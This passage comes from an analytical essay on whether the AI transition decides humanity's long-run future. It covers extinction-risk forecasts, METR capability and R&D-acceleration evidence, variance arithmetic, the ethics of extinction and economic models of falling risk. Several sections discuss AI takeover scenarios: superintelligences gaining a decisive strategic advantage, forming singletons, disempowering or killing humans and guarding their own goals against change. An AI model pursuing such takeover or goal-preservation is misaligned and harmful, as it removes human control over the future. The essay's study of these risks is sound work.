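The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gathered forecasts more systematically. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) reports that it recruited about 170 people, half of them superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events over short periods, and half specialists in the risks under discussion. Participants made forecasts alone, debated them within their own group, then debated again in mixed groups, and could revise their answers after each stage. The superforecasters' final median for extinction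 caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the domain experts' was 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.1% and 12%. Both groups thought extinction several times less likely than a catastrophe of at least that size. Bernard puts the gap at one to two orders of magnitude, which fits the tournament's forecasts for earlier dates better than those for 2100.

Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people but involve much less thought. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When the question asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely. Different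 people answered the two versions, and the wording apparently affected the answers as much as anything they knew about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which over half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is evidence of concern but not of any particular probability, since a person could favour slowing down whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

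The newest systematic figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Its expert panel, questioned in May and June 2026, gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100. In September, the institute asked four leading AI models a similar question, defining a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of people, and their median forecast was 12.3%. The best models now roughly match superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, but the benchmark uses questions that resolve soon, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

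Individual experts have given higher figures. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as an estimate of extinction, but Amodei's phrase is much broader and also covers disasters that humanity would survive.

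| Source of estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next century | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 5% |
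| Four AI models, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 12.3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |

Only the tournament and Hubinger estimate the risk of extinction separately. If the tournament's ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk still hold, the expert panel's 5% estimate for catastrophe would imply an extinction risk of about 1%.

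Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific but aren't based on data. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number and calling it P(doom), short for "probability of doom". They are right that no record of past cases supports these figures. Each figure is better read as a summary of someone's reasoning, which can still be good or bad, and the difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

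### When could the danger begin?

The period of danger begins when AI systems become able to overpower humanity, and recent evidence suggests that this could happen soon. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and the update, which adds much longer tasks, shows some abilities still improving exponentially.

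Models are weaker where success is hard to define. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a good research direction requires this kind of judgment, so long time horizons on software tasks don't yet mean that AI can run research alone.

METR also studied research at Anthropic directly. It estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these estimates well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

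The estimate has nonetheless changed forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Most of their simpler methods extend recent trends and date the superhuman researcher to between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

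Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, and they later raised that figure to 75%. The new estimate puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of that scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but swings this large suggest that the dates could move a long way again with the next report, in either direction.

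Some experts think the danger is already close. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November he said AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Neither remark is a forecast of extinction, despite the headline of Chivers's article.

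### Would it also be brief?

All of this evidence is about when the period of high risk begins. The period ends only when something prevents later AI systems, and the people who use them, from causing the same catastrophe. Rapid progress could bring that protection sooner, for instance by producing an aligned system able to provide it, but it could equally produce dangerous systems faster than anyone learns to control them.

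Progress could also stall after AI automates AI research but before it reaches superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that this automation will then set off an intelligence explosion, with progress accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson updated strongly towards the first claim but only moderately towards the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

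If the first claim is true and the second false, the world might contain millions of AI systems roughly as capable as people, running companies and weapons. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this many systems could threaten humanity even if none were superintelligent. But they might also be unable to make the world safe, so the risk could persist. A 2% annual risk of catastrophe adds up to about 4% over two years and about 64% over fifty.

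The 2026 forecasts cover several dates, so they roughly show whether people expect a narrow peak. The next table converts them into the average annual risk of an AI-caused catastrophe in each period, given that none has happened before that period.

| Period | Expert panel | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.06% | 0.14% |

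The risk forecast by the AI models peaks between 2031 and 2050 and then falls by half, while the risk forecast by the experts is almost flat. Neither forecast shows anything like the hundredfold fall that would make work on this century's risk a hundred times as valuable as later work.

But these figures are compatible with a narrow peak, because uncertainty about its timing would flatten the forecasts. A forecaster who is sure that the danger will last only two years, but thinks those years are equally likely to come at any time before 2100, will give level annual risks across the whole century. To find out how long forecasters expect the peak to last, we would have to ask them how much risk would remain 10 or 50 years after superintelligence arrives, if humanity survives its arrival.

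### The sceptics' case

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad challenges the claim that AI would pass quickly from human to vastly superhuman ability. He notes that ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For self-improvement to accelerate, each gain in an AI's ability would have to produce enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain. Any part of the process that AI couldn't speed up, such as building hardware, would hold back the rest. Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement in what machines can do.

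The evidence from Anthropic counts against the strongest versions of this argument. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson thinks that a doubling in pace that came largely from extra research labour rules out the view that such labour helps little without more computing power. This evidence doesn't show that the acceleration will last until superintelligence. If Thorstad is right and progress is slow, people would have more time to prepare, which might lower the peak, but dangerous systems would also exist for longer without a superintelligence to guard against them.

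Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a different objection, based on how AI performs inside the companies that build it. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths that benchmark trends predict are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google reports. Naam says the gap is growing. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary work. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is based on the pace of progress there and not on task lengths alone, but the public can't see the evidence for that estimate.

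The superforecasters' low figures may be the best evidence on the sceptical side. Their median for extinction by AI was about an eighth of the domain experts', and many hours of debate did not close the gap. The experts' figures may be higher because people who already think a risk is serious are more likely to work on it. Clancy estimates that domain experts' annual figures for extinction from biological catastrophes were also higher, at 140 times the superforecasters'.

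Later events have weakened the superforecasters' position on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Superforecasters should now raise their probability of extinction considerably if it was low mainly because they thought powerful AI was far away, but much less if they mainly doubted that a hostile AI could kill everyone. The 2026 expert panel had already seen most of this progress, and it gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with the 12% that the tournament's experts had given four years earlier.

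## Would extinction or an AI takeover settle the long-run future?

We could estimate the peak risk perfectly and still not know how much of the future depends on the AI transition. Premise 3 holds only if the transition ends in either permanent catastrophe or lasting safety. But humanity might survive it and still die out later, and a world taken over by AI might turn out well. In either case, the transition would have less influence on the long-run future than the argument assumes.

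### How much would the transition decide?

Long-run variance measures how much the possible long-run futures differ in value, given the probabilities we would assign them today. It is the average squared distance between each future's value and the mean, with likelier futures counting for more. A hinge of history is a time that resolves much of this variance, so that people who know how it went can judge far better how good the rest of the future will be. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill roughly estimates that events this century will reduce the variance by about a third, mostly through changes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

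An outcome is absorbing if the world never leaves it. Christian Tarsney, in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, examines the objection that the very long-run effects of our actions may be nearly impossible to predict. Absorbing outcomes matter to anyone who hopes to influence the distant future, because we only need to predict whether they will happen. If they do, they will still hold in a million years. But an absorbing outcome might not fix the *value* of the future. For example, humans might lose control of the world to machines forever, while the machines keep changing what they do with it.

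The law of total variance separates what the transition decides from what it leaves open. Let *V* be the value of the future and *T* the outcome of the transition. Then:

Var(*V*) = Var(E[*V* | *T*]) + E[Var(*V* | *T*)]

Var means variance, E means expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". Var(E[*V* | *T*]) is the variance the transition resolves, and E[Var(*V* | *T*)] is the average variance that remains once people know how the transition ended.

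Suppose that humanity survives the transition with probability 0.9, and that a lasting good future is worth 1 and extinction at any time is worth 0. If survival guarantees the good future, the transition resolves all the variance in the future's value. Now suppose instead that later disasters cause extinction in half of the cases where humanity survives the transition. The expected value given survival is then 0.5, so the transition resolves a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0225. After survival, the future is still equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, which is a variance of 0.25. Multiplying by the 0.9 chance of survival leaves 0.225 unresolved, so the transition resolves about 9% of the total.

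| Surviving worlds that later disasters destroy | Share of variance that the transition resolves |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The transition resolves more than half of the variance only if later disasters destroy fewer than about 9% of the worlds that survive it. All later risk combined must be at least slightly lower than the risk of the transition.

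A century can be unusually pivotal without meeting that demanding condition. At a later risk of 0.1% per century, disasters would take about 69,000 years to destroy half of the surviving worlds. If we judge the future over that period, the transition resolves 9% of the variance and the century after it resolves only about 0.09%. The transition is then a hundred times as pivotal as the next century, which is the ratio *r*/*r<sub>l</sub>*, but 91% of the variance is still left to be resolved later.

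A time can also be pivotal without giving people influence. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has an opportunity to shape the entire future of humanity but has no way to know it, and so can do nothing useful with it.

### Extinction with nothing left

Even if every human died, our part of the universe might not stay empty. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers an extinction that most other mammals survive. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would then develop the intelligence and culture to rebuild civilisation, since Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle the region at around 50%. Together, these estimates leave at most about a 25% chance that the region stays empty.

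If the replacements would be as good as we would have been, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first seems. The transition also settles less of the long-run future. Suppose again that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and that survival guarantees a good future. If extinction leaves a 75% chance of an equally good replacement, the transition resolves only about 23% of the variance in the future's value.

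These probabilities are guesses, and they may be too high. Only one species on Earth has ever developed advanced technology, and astronomers have found no sign of it elsewhere. The argument also fits a pandemic better than an AI takeover, because machines that killed everyone and kept control of the planet would probably not leave it free for another species. The AI transition could still leave Earth with neither people nor machines in control, for instance if people used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, or if hostile systems killed us and then broke down for lack of power and repairs.

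How bad an empty future would be is a moral question. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that a catastrophe gets worse as it kills more people. The disagreement concerns what happens when the last person dies:

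- On **equivalence views**, it gets no worse, because the badness of extinction consists entirely in the suffering and early deaths.
- On **further-loss views**, it suddenly gets worse, perhaps enormously so, because everything that future people would have enjoyed or achieved is lost too.
- On **pro-extinctionist views**, Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist, although most people who hold this view condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

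The AI argument depends on a further-loss view, which counts the missing future as a loss. Parfit held this view and argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. An equivalence theorist can agree with every number in the variance example and deny that the missing future is a loss. Torres is an equivalence theorist, with some qualifications, and still thinks that people should do a great deal to prevent extinction, because the deaths of eight billion people would be so terrible. That is a strong reason to reduce the risk from AI, but it doesn't depend on what would happen in a million years.

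### Extinction with an AI civilisation in our place

Suppose that superintelligent machines kill everyone and carry on without us. Bostrom's broad definition of humanity would include them. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological, so whether their definition includes the machines depends on what the machines are like. Most people mean only *Homo sapiens*. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, finds no clear agreement among philosophers about what the word means.

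In a companion article, *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), Torres argues that these differences hide a serious conflict. Two people can both say they oppose human extinction while one wants to preserve our species and the other hopes to replace it with something superior. Torres would call the second person a pro-extinctionist. Successors could also have moral status without human endorsement. Machines with rich conscious lives might deserve moral concern even if they had murdered their makers, who would be unlikely to have endorsed them as successors.

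Unlike an extinction that leaves no AI behind, an AI takeover leaves machines that can settle other star systems, stop new species from rising and hold territory against aliens. MacAskill expects that an AI that had disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. Someone who works to prevent a takeover is therefore trying to change which civilisation fills our part of the universe. If they do this for the sake of the long-run future, they must judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one.

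Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) observes that people who believe only extinction has lasting effects should try to maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives, and that this aim gives no support to work on AI alignment, since an AI civilisation would also be human-originating. This conclusion is startling, but it follows unless one claims that the AIs' values would last and would make the future worse.

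Extinction or an AI takeover might settle the long-run future. If AIs took over, had no experiences, and kept a fixed goal unrelated to anyone's welfare, the future would be worth roughly nothing for as long as they lasted. Their takeover would be at least as final as human extinction that left no AIs behind, because they could stop anyone else from making better use of the same resources. But their goals might drift, or they might fight each other and die out, possibly leaving no mammals from which intelligent life could evolve again.

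The AIs might also have valuable lives. If survival guarantees humans a good future, but an AI civilisation has a one-in-four chance of being just as good, the transition resolves about 73% of the variance in the example. If the AI civilisation were *certain* to be just as good, there would be no variance to resolve, because the long-run value of the future would be the same even after a takeover in which the machines killed eight billion people. This odd result is a good reason not to treat long-run value as the only thing that matters.

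An AI civilisation could also be worse than nothing, for instance if it contained vast numbers of suffering minds. This possibility makes the transition more decisive, whereas the chance that an AI civilisation has good experiences makes it less so. If an AI civilisation counts as −1 and later disasters destroy half of the worlds in which humanity survives, the transition resolves nearly half of the variance, compared with 9% when the bad outcome counts as 0.

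### Humans alive but powerless

A takeover need not kill everyone. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people will probably live comfortably but permanently without power, with a tiny share of the universe's resources. A superintelligence would have no practical use for humans, so it would have no reason to exploit them as people exploit farm animals. Keeping them alive and well would take so little of its resources that even slight goodwill might be enough for it to do so. Similarly, most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it easily and safely.

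Commenters on the post doubt that slight goodwill is enough. One calls the balance very fragile, because the machines would let us die out if they valued us a little less and would share power if they valued us a little more. Another repeats Yudkowsky's analogy that the sunlight Earth needs would be about as small a share of a superintelligence's wealth as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's, and billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who wants them. The author replies that humanity as a whole is a much more noticeable cause than any one person, and that a superintelligence could spare the resources to save it.

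Survivors could in theory regain control, but a superintelligence far ahead of them could easily prevent it. A change in the machines' attitude is more likely to free them, but that attitude could also worsen. The author thinks the machines' goodwill would last indefinitely if they kept their own values from drifting. In the comments, the author also accepts that a very stingy superintelligence might let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, which would make human extinction temporary.

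*Beyond Existential Risk* counts disempowerment as an existential catastrophe if the AI makes the future nearly worthless, even if it conserves humans as we have conserved giant pandas. People could reach roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. If value grows in proportion to resources, a contented humanity confined to one of them has almost none of the value it could have had, so comfortable captivity is about as great a loss as extinction. On an equivalence view, the two are very different because extinction would kill eight billion people, while a comfortable takeover might kill no one.

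The answer changes again if value levels off as the future gets larger. The same paper describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, and says that by ordinary intuitions it has at least a significant fraction of the best possible value. A generous AI could allow something very similar, so on this view a takeover might reduce the value of the long-run future surprisingly little. Forethought's paper rejects the view, partly because it makes the best action today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared. That objection is serious, but so is the intuition supporting the view, since few people would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction in exchange for a 0.1% chance of something even better than that utopia.

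### Is a takeover as final as extinction?

The argument that an AI takeover would be permanent starts with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. A superintelligence with this advantage could disable its rivals and establish a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to itself. Nobody else could then take back control. The system would also have a reason to protect its goals, since a later version with different goals would not pursue the current ones. It might do this by checking new copies of itself against stored originals.

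In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that an AI takeover might settle the long-run future, even though no human empire has lasted forever, because the causes of past upheaval may not continue. Rulers have died, failed to pass on their values, and faced foreign rivals and unexpected inventions. A singleton made of copyable software might face none of these problems once it had discovered nearly all the technology there is to discover. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot.

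Control that is temporary at first could become permanent. MacAskill describes rulers who are secure for only ten years but use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". His example is a human government, but the same reasoning could apply to an AI that had just taken over and still depended on human workers.

All this makes it plausible that an AI takeover would be permanent, but much less certain than that extinction would be. The post *What is lock-in* reports a definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, on which values are locked in if there is an AI singleton *and* its values do not change over time. A takeover would meet at most the first condition, and it might not meet even that, because several AI systems could take power together without ever forming a singleton. MacAskill accepts a similar point about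 human dictators, who could later give up power or rethink their values, though he expects that they usually wouldn't. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, names lock-in as a weak point of his own case in *Weak point in "most important century"* and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

The same doubts apply to the good outcome. If an AI can't keep its goals for millions of years, an aligned guardian may eventually fail too. Worlds that began with a takeover could then end up much like worlds that began with successful alignment, and the AI transition would resolve little of the variance in the long-run future. Extinction that left no AI behind would be permanent for our species whether or not AIs can keep their goals. But a hostile superintelligence that killed us would probably survive, since it would have strong reasons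 to. The claim that the main catastrophe would be permanent is therefore weaker in the argument about AI than it was in older arguments about asteroids or nuclear war.

Even if an aligned AI did last, survival would not guarantee a future worth 1. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the idea that likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless. Different groups may divide up space and use their shares well or badly, so the future could have any value in between. If the value of a surviving world is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, survival accounts for less than a quarter of the variance in the future's value in the example. Decisions about who controls the first superintelligent systems, and for what purposes, could determine much of the rest in the same few years.

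Those decisions can conflict with reducing extinction risk. In one of the paper's examples, terrorists have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity with advanced bioweapons, and only a strong world government can remove the danger. But that government would entrench authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. The expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, so by this measure humanity should accept the 1% risk.

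## Could risk fall without help from AI?

Sagan, Parfit and Ord hoped that wiser politics or space settlement would end the dangerous period, and economists have since suggested that people will pay for safety once they are rich enough. If any of these would soon make the world safe, the risk will fall even if nobody builds an aligned superintelligence, and AI is only one of several hazards humanity has to survive until then. Otherwise, premise 3 depends on AI to lower the risk as well as raise it.

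Risk would have to fall from Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 this century to about 1 in 600 per century for work now to be worth a hundred times as much as later work.

### A wiser civilisation

Ord treats humanity as a single agent that is still immature and could acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not.

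In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad complains that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would make the world safe. Bostrom once suggested that an optimist could expect the "sanity level" of humanity to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this reasonable but points out that such trends are moderate and familiar. They give no reason to expect risk to fall by several orders of magnitude.

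Thorstad tries to estimate how much one virtue, unity, could reduce the risk. A country with 5% of the world's population bears only about 5% of the loss from a global catastrophe, so it has too little reason to pay for preventing one. If all countries merged into a single actor, that actor would bear the whole loss, and reducing the risk would matter to it twenty times as much. Thorstad takes this twentyfold increase as the most that unity could add. Even if the risk fell in proportion, it would drop only from 1 in 6 to 1 in 120.

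This calculation includes how much more a united world would care about the danger, but not the danger that division creates. Two rival powers may both build weapons that neither wants to exist, because each is afraid of falling behind. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argues that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people are. If rivalry causes most of the risk, uniting rival powers could reduce the risk more than twentyfold, but that would take something close to a world government. Thorstad's examples of growing unity are the United Nations and agreements on trade and climate, which leave the rivalry in place.

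Thorstad's doubts about patience are harder to answer. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, and such reforms have given climate risks more weight. But to end the time of perils through patience, a mostly impatient public would have to make great sacrifices for people in the far future. Voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they were. Thorstad allows that several virtues together might be enough, but nobody has shown how, so we have little reason to expect wisdom to end the time of perils within a century or two.

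### A richer civilisation

The economic argument can work even if people stay as selfish and impatient as they are now. It borrows an idea from research on pollution. Industrialising countries pollute more as they grow, but once people are rich enough they care more about clean air than about a little extra income, and pollution falls. A graph of pollution against income then looks like an upside-down U, which economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extended the idea to existential risk with this formula:

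*δ<sub>t</sub>* = *δ* × *C<sub>t</sub>*<sup>*ε*</sup> × *H<sub>t</sub>*<sup>−*β*</sup>

Here *δ<sub>t</sub>* is the hazard rate at time *t*, roughly the chance of catastrophe per year. *C<sub>t</sub>* is the world's total consumption, and *H<sub>t</sub>* is its total output of safety goods, which range from arms-control treaties to protective measures in laboratories. The constant *δ* sets the general level of danger. The exponent *ε* sets how strongly consumption raises the risk, and *β* how strongly safety goods lower it. In Aschenbrenner's main simulation, *ε* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.3, so doubling both consumption and the output of safety goods raises the risk by about 7%, since 2<sup>0.1</sup> is about 1.07.

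If *ε* is larger than *β*, a society that always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety is doomed, because its risk grows with its economy. Aschenbrenner thinks *ε* is probably larger. The danger has grown over the past century, even though the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen.

Growing wealth can save such a society by changing that share. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. They therefore move workers and scientists from consumption to safety. Whether they do so fast enough depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the risk eventually falls exponentially towards zero.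 Most evidence from financial and labour markets puts *γ* above 1.

The risk therefore follows its own upside-down U. It rises while people are rich enough to build dangerous things but not rich enough to spend much on safety, and later it falls. This result doesn't depend on people caring about the distant future, since in the simulation they discount future welfare by 2% a year. Clancy describes the change as a "pivot to safety" and thinks models of this kind seem consistent with the data.

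Aschenbrenner also found that catastrophe is certain if *ε* is too far above *β*, because the growing economy then adds danger faster than research can remove it, even when nearly everyone works on safety. He calls this case "surprisingly possible". The threshold depends on how well research turns a growing population into new ideas. It is one and a half times *β* on the most pessimistic estimate he cites, and three times *β* on the most optimistic.

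Thorstad considers the model one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he has three objections. First, most people who fear extinction this century fear engineered diseases and hostile AI, and these dangers grow with technology, not consumption. Buying fewer cars and clothes would not make a rogue AI less likely. Second, he doubts that more work on safety always makes the world safer. A technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and he thinks mining and military uses would make the latter more likely. Third, Aschenbrenner assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, but every country benefits from the safety that others pay for, so each has a reason to spend too little.

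### How far does the newer model answer Thorstad?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model and wrote that they believe the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism. Technology now drives the risk:

*δ<sub>t</sub>* = *δ̄* × *A<sub>t</sub>*<sup>*α*</sup> × *x<sub>t</sub>*<sup>*β*</sup>

*A<sub>t</sub>* is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and *x<sub>t</sub>* is the fraction of this maximum that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous production methods or paying for things like pandemic detection. In the paper's simulation, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same fraction, the risk doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level instead, *x* halves, and the risk falls by half.

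This answers the objection about consumption. Technological progress always raises the risk unless policy changes, and the upside-down U still appears when *γ* is above 1. The answer to the objection about safety work is weaker. The result requires *β* to be larger than *α*, which means people can always reduce the risk by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. This assumption is false if some technology creates a danger that no amount of money can remove. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that without the assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

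Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. In Gan's example, an AI company must make its final model about 57 times less dangerous to stay under a limit on monthly risk. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months if it gets all the company's computing power, so the company needs at least 17 months. If research is half as productive, the company needs about 34 months, but the scenario allows only 30.

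The objection that countries will pay too little for safety mostly still applies, because the new model still has a single planner who chooses the best policy for everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting failure of policy could overturn their results, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that present policy is far from the best one. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, and they call current investment in AI safety alarmingly low. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to build AI with general human-level abilities. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings that AI sooner, but it makes disaster more likely in some conditions and less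 likely in others.

Suppose, though, that policy is as good as the model assumes. In the simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in roughly 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe of its own making. The future would then be very valuable, and preventing extinction would be important.

However, this century hardly stands out in the simulation. The risk eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than a thousand years to drop a hundredfold. The total risk is roughly 14% over the next hundred years and 9% over the hundred after that. (These figures follow from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations but aren't in their paper.) Cutting the risk by a tenth would be worth less than twice as much now as it would be to people living a century later. The simulation's settings were chosen partly to make the paper's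 graph clear, and other settings would make the risk fall faster or slower. But a slow fall is natural in this model, because people buy more safety only as they grow richer, and the simulated economy's technology improves by just 2% a year.

Faster growth would shorten the dangerous period. Growiec and Prettner expect that once AI can do all human work, output could grow about as fast as computing power, which by their estimate has historically grown 20–30% a year. If technology in the simulation improved by 25% a year, the risk would fall by about 5% a year in the long run, and a hundredfold drop would take around 90 years. That is close to the short peak that the AI argument depends on, but the growth would come from AI that people would first have to build and survive.

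The model also fits state risks better than transition risks. Faster progress means fewer years of exposure to a state risk, and jumping ahead by ten years would raise the simulated chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. But if introducing each new technology carries a fixed risk, the total risk is the same however quickly the technologies arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can make faster growth safer even then, though they expect that in other plausible models it would not. In the abstract of a newer version, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all progress forever, but it gives much less guidance about a single dangerous step such as building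 superintelligence.

### Settling other planets

Settling space protects people well against disasters that strike one planet at a time. If each of ten self-sufficient settlements had an independent 20% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. A disaster that reached every settlement would cancel this advantage.

Asteroids and supervolcanoes are the first kind of disaster, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 for the next century, so removing them would barely change his total of 1 in 6, or about 17%. He expects the risk from AI to be almost completely correlated across planets, meaning that if AI destroys people on one, it will probably destroy them on all. Even if settlement removed every danger except unaligned AI, his total would fall only to about 10%.

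Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence in control of Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", and he thinks people able to release a pandemic on Earth could probably also get it to nearby planets. He accepts that settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a spreading catastrophe. But humanity won't have such settlements for many millennia, which is far too late to make the dangerous period short.

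Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that a long future does not require every settlement to be safe, because it would be enough for a minority to survive. Hostile AI and designs for diseases can travel as information, but someone at the destination has to receive them. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and would cut off contact. A few might have their own superintelligence to keep intruders out, while others might give up modern technology. Attacking them over such distances would be difficult, and Rendall thinks an attacker would need strange motives to try.

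One commenter on the post objected that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably reach every settlement in the solar system. The commenter added that an AI with a reason to kill isolated people on Earth, perhaps to take all available resources, would have the same reason to kill them on Pluto. Another commenter doubted that people could live on another planet without technology at least as advanced as ours. That is a serious problem for Rendall's low-technology refuges, since settlers who gave up their machines would probably lose their air and water too.

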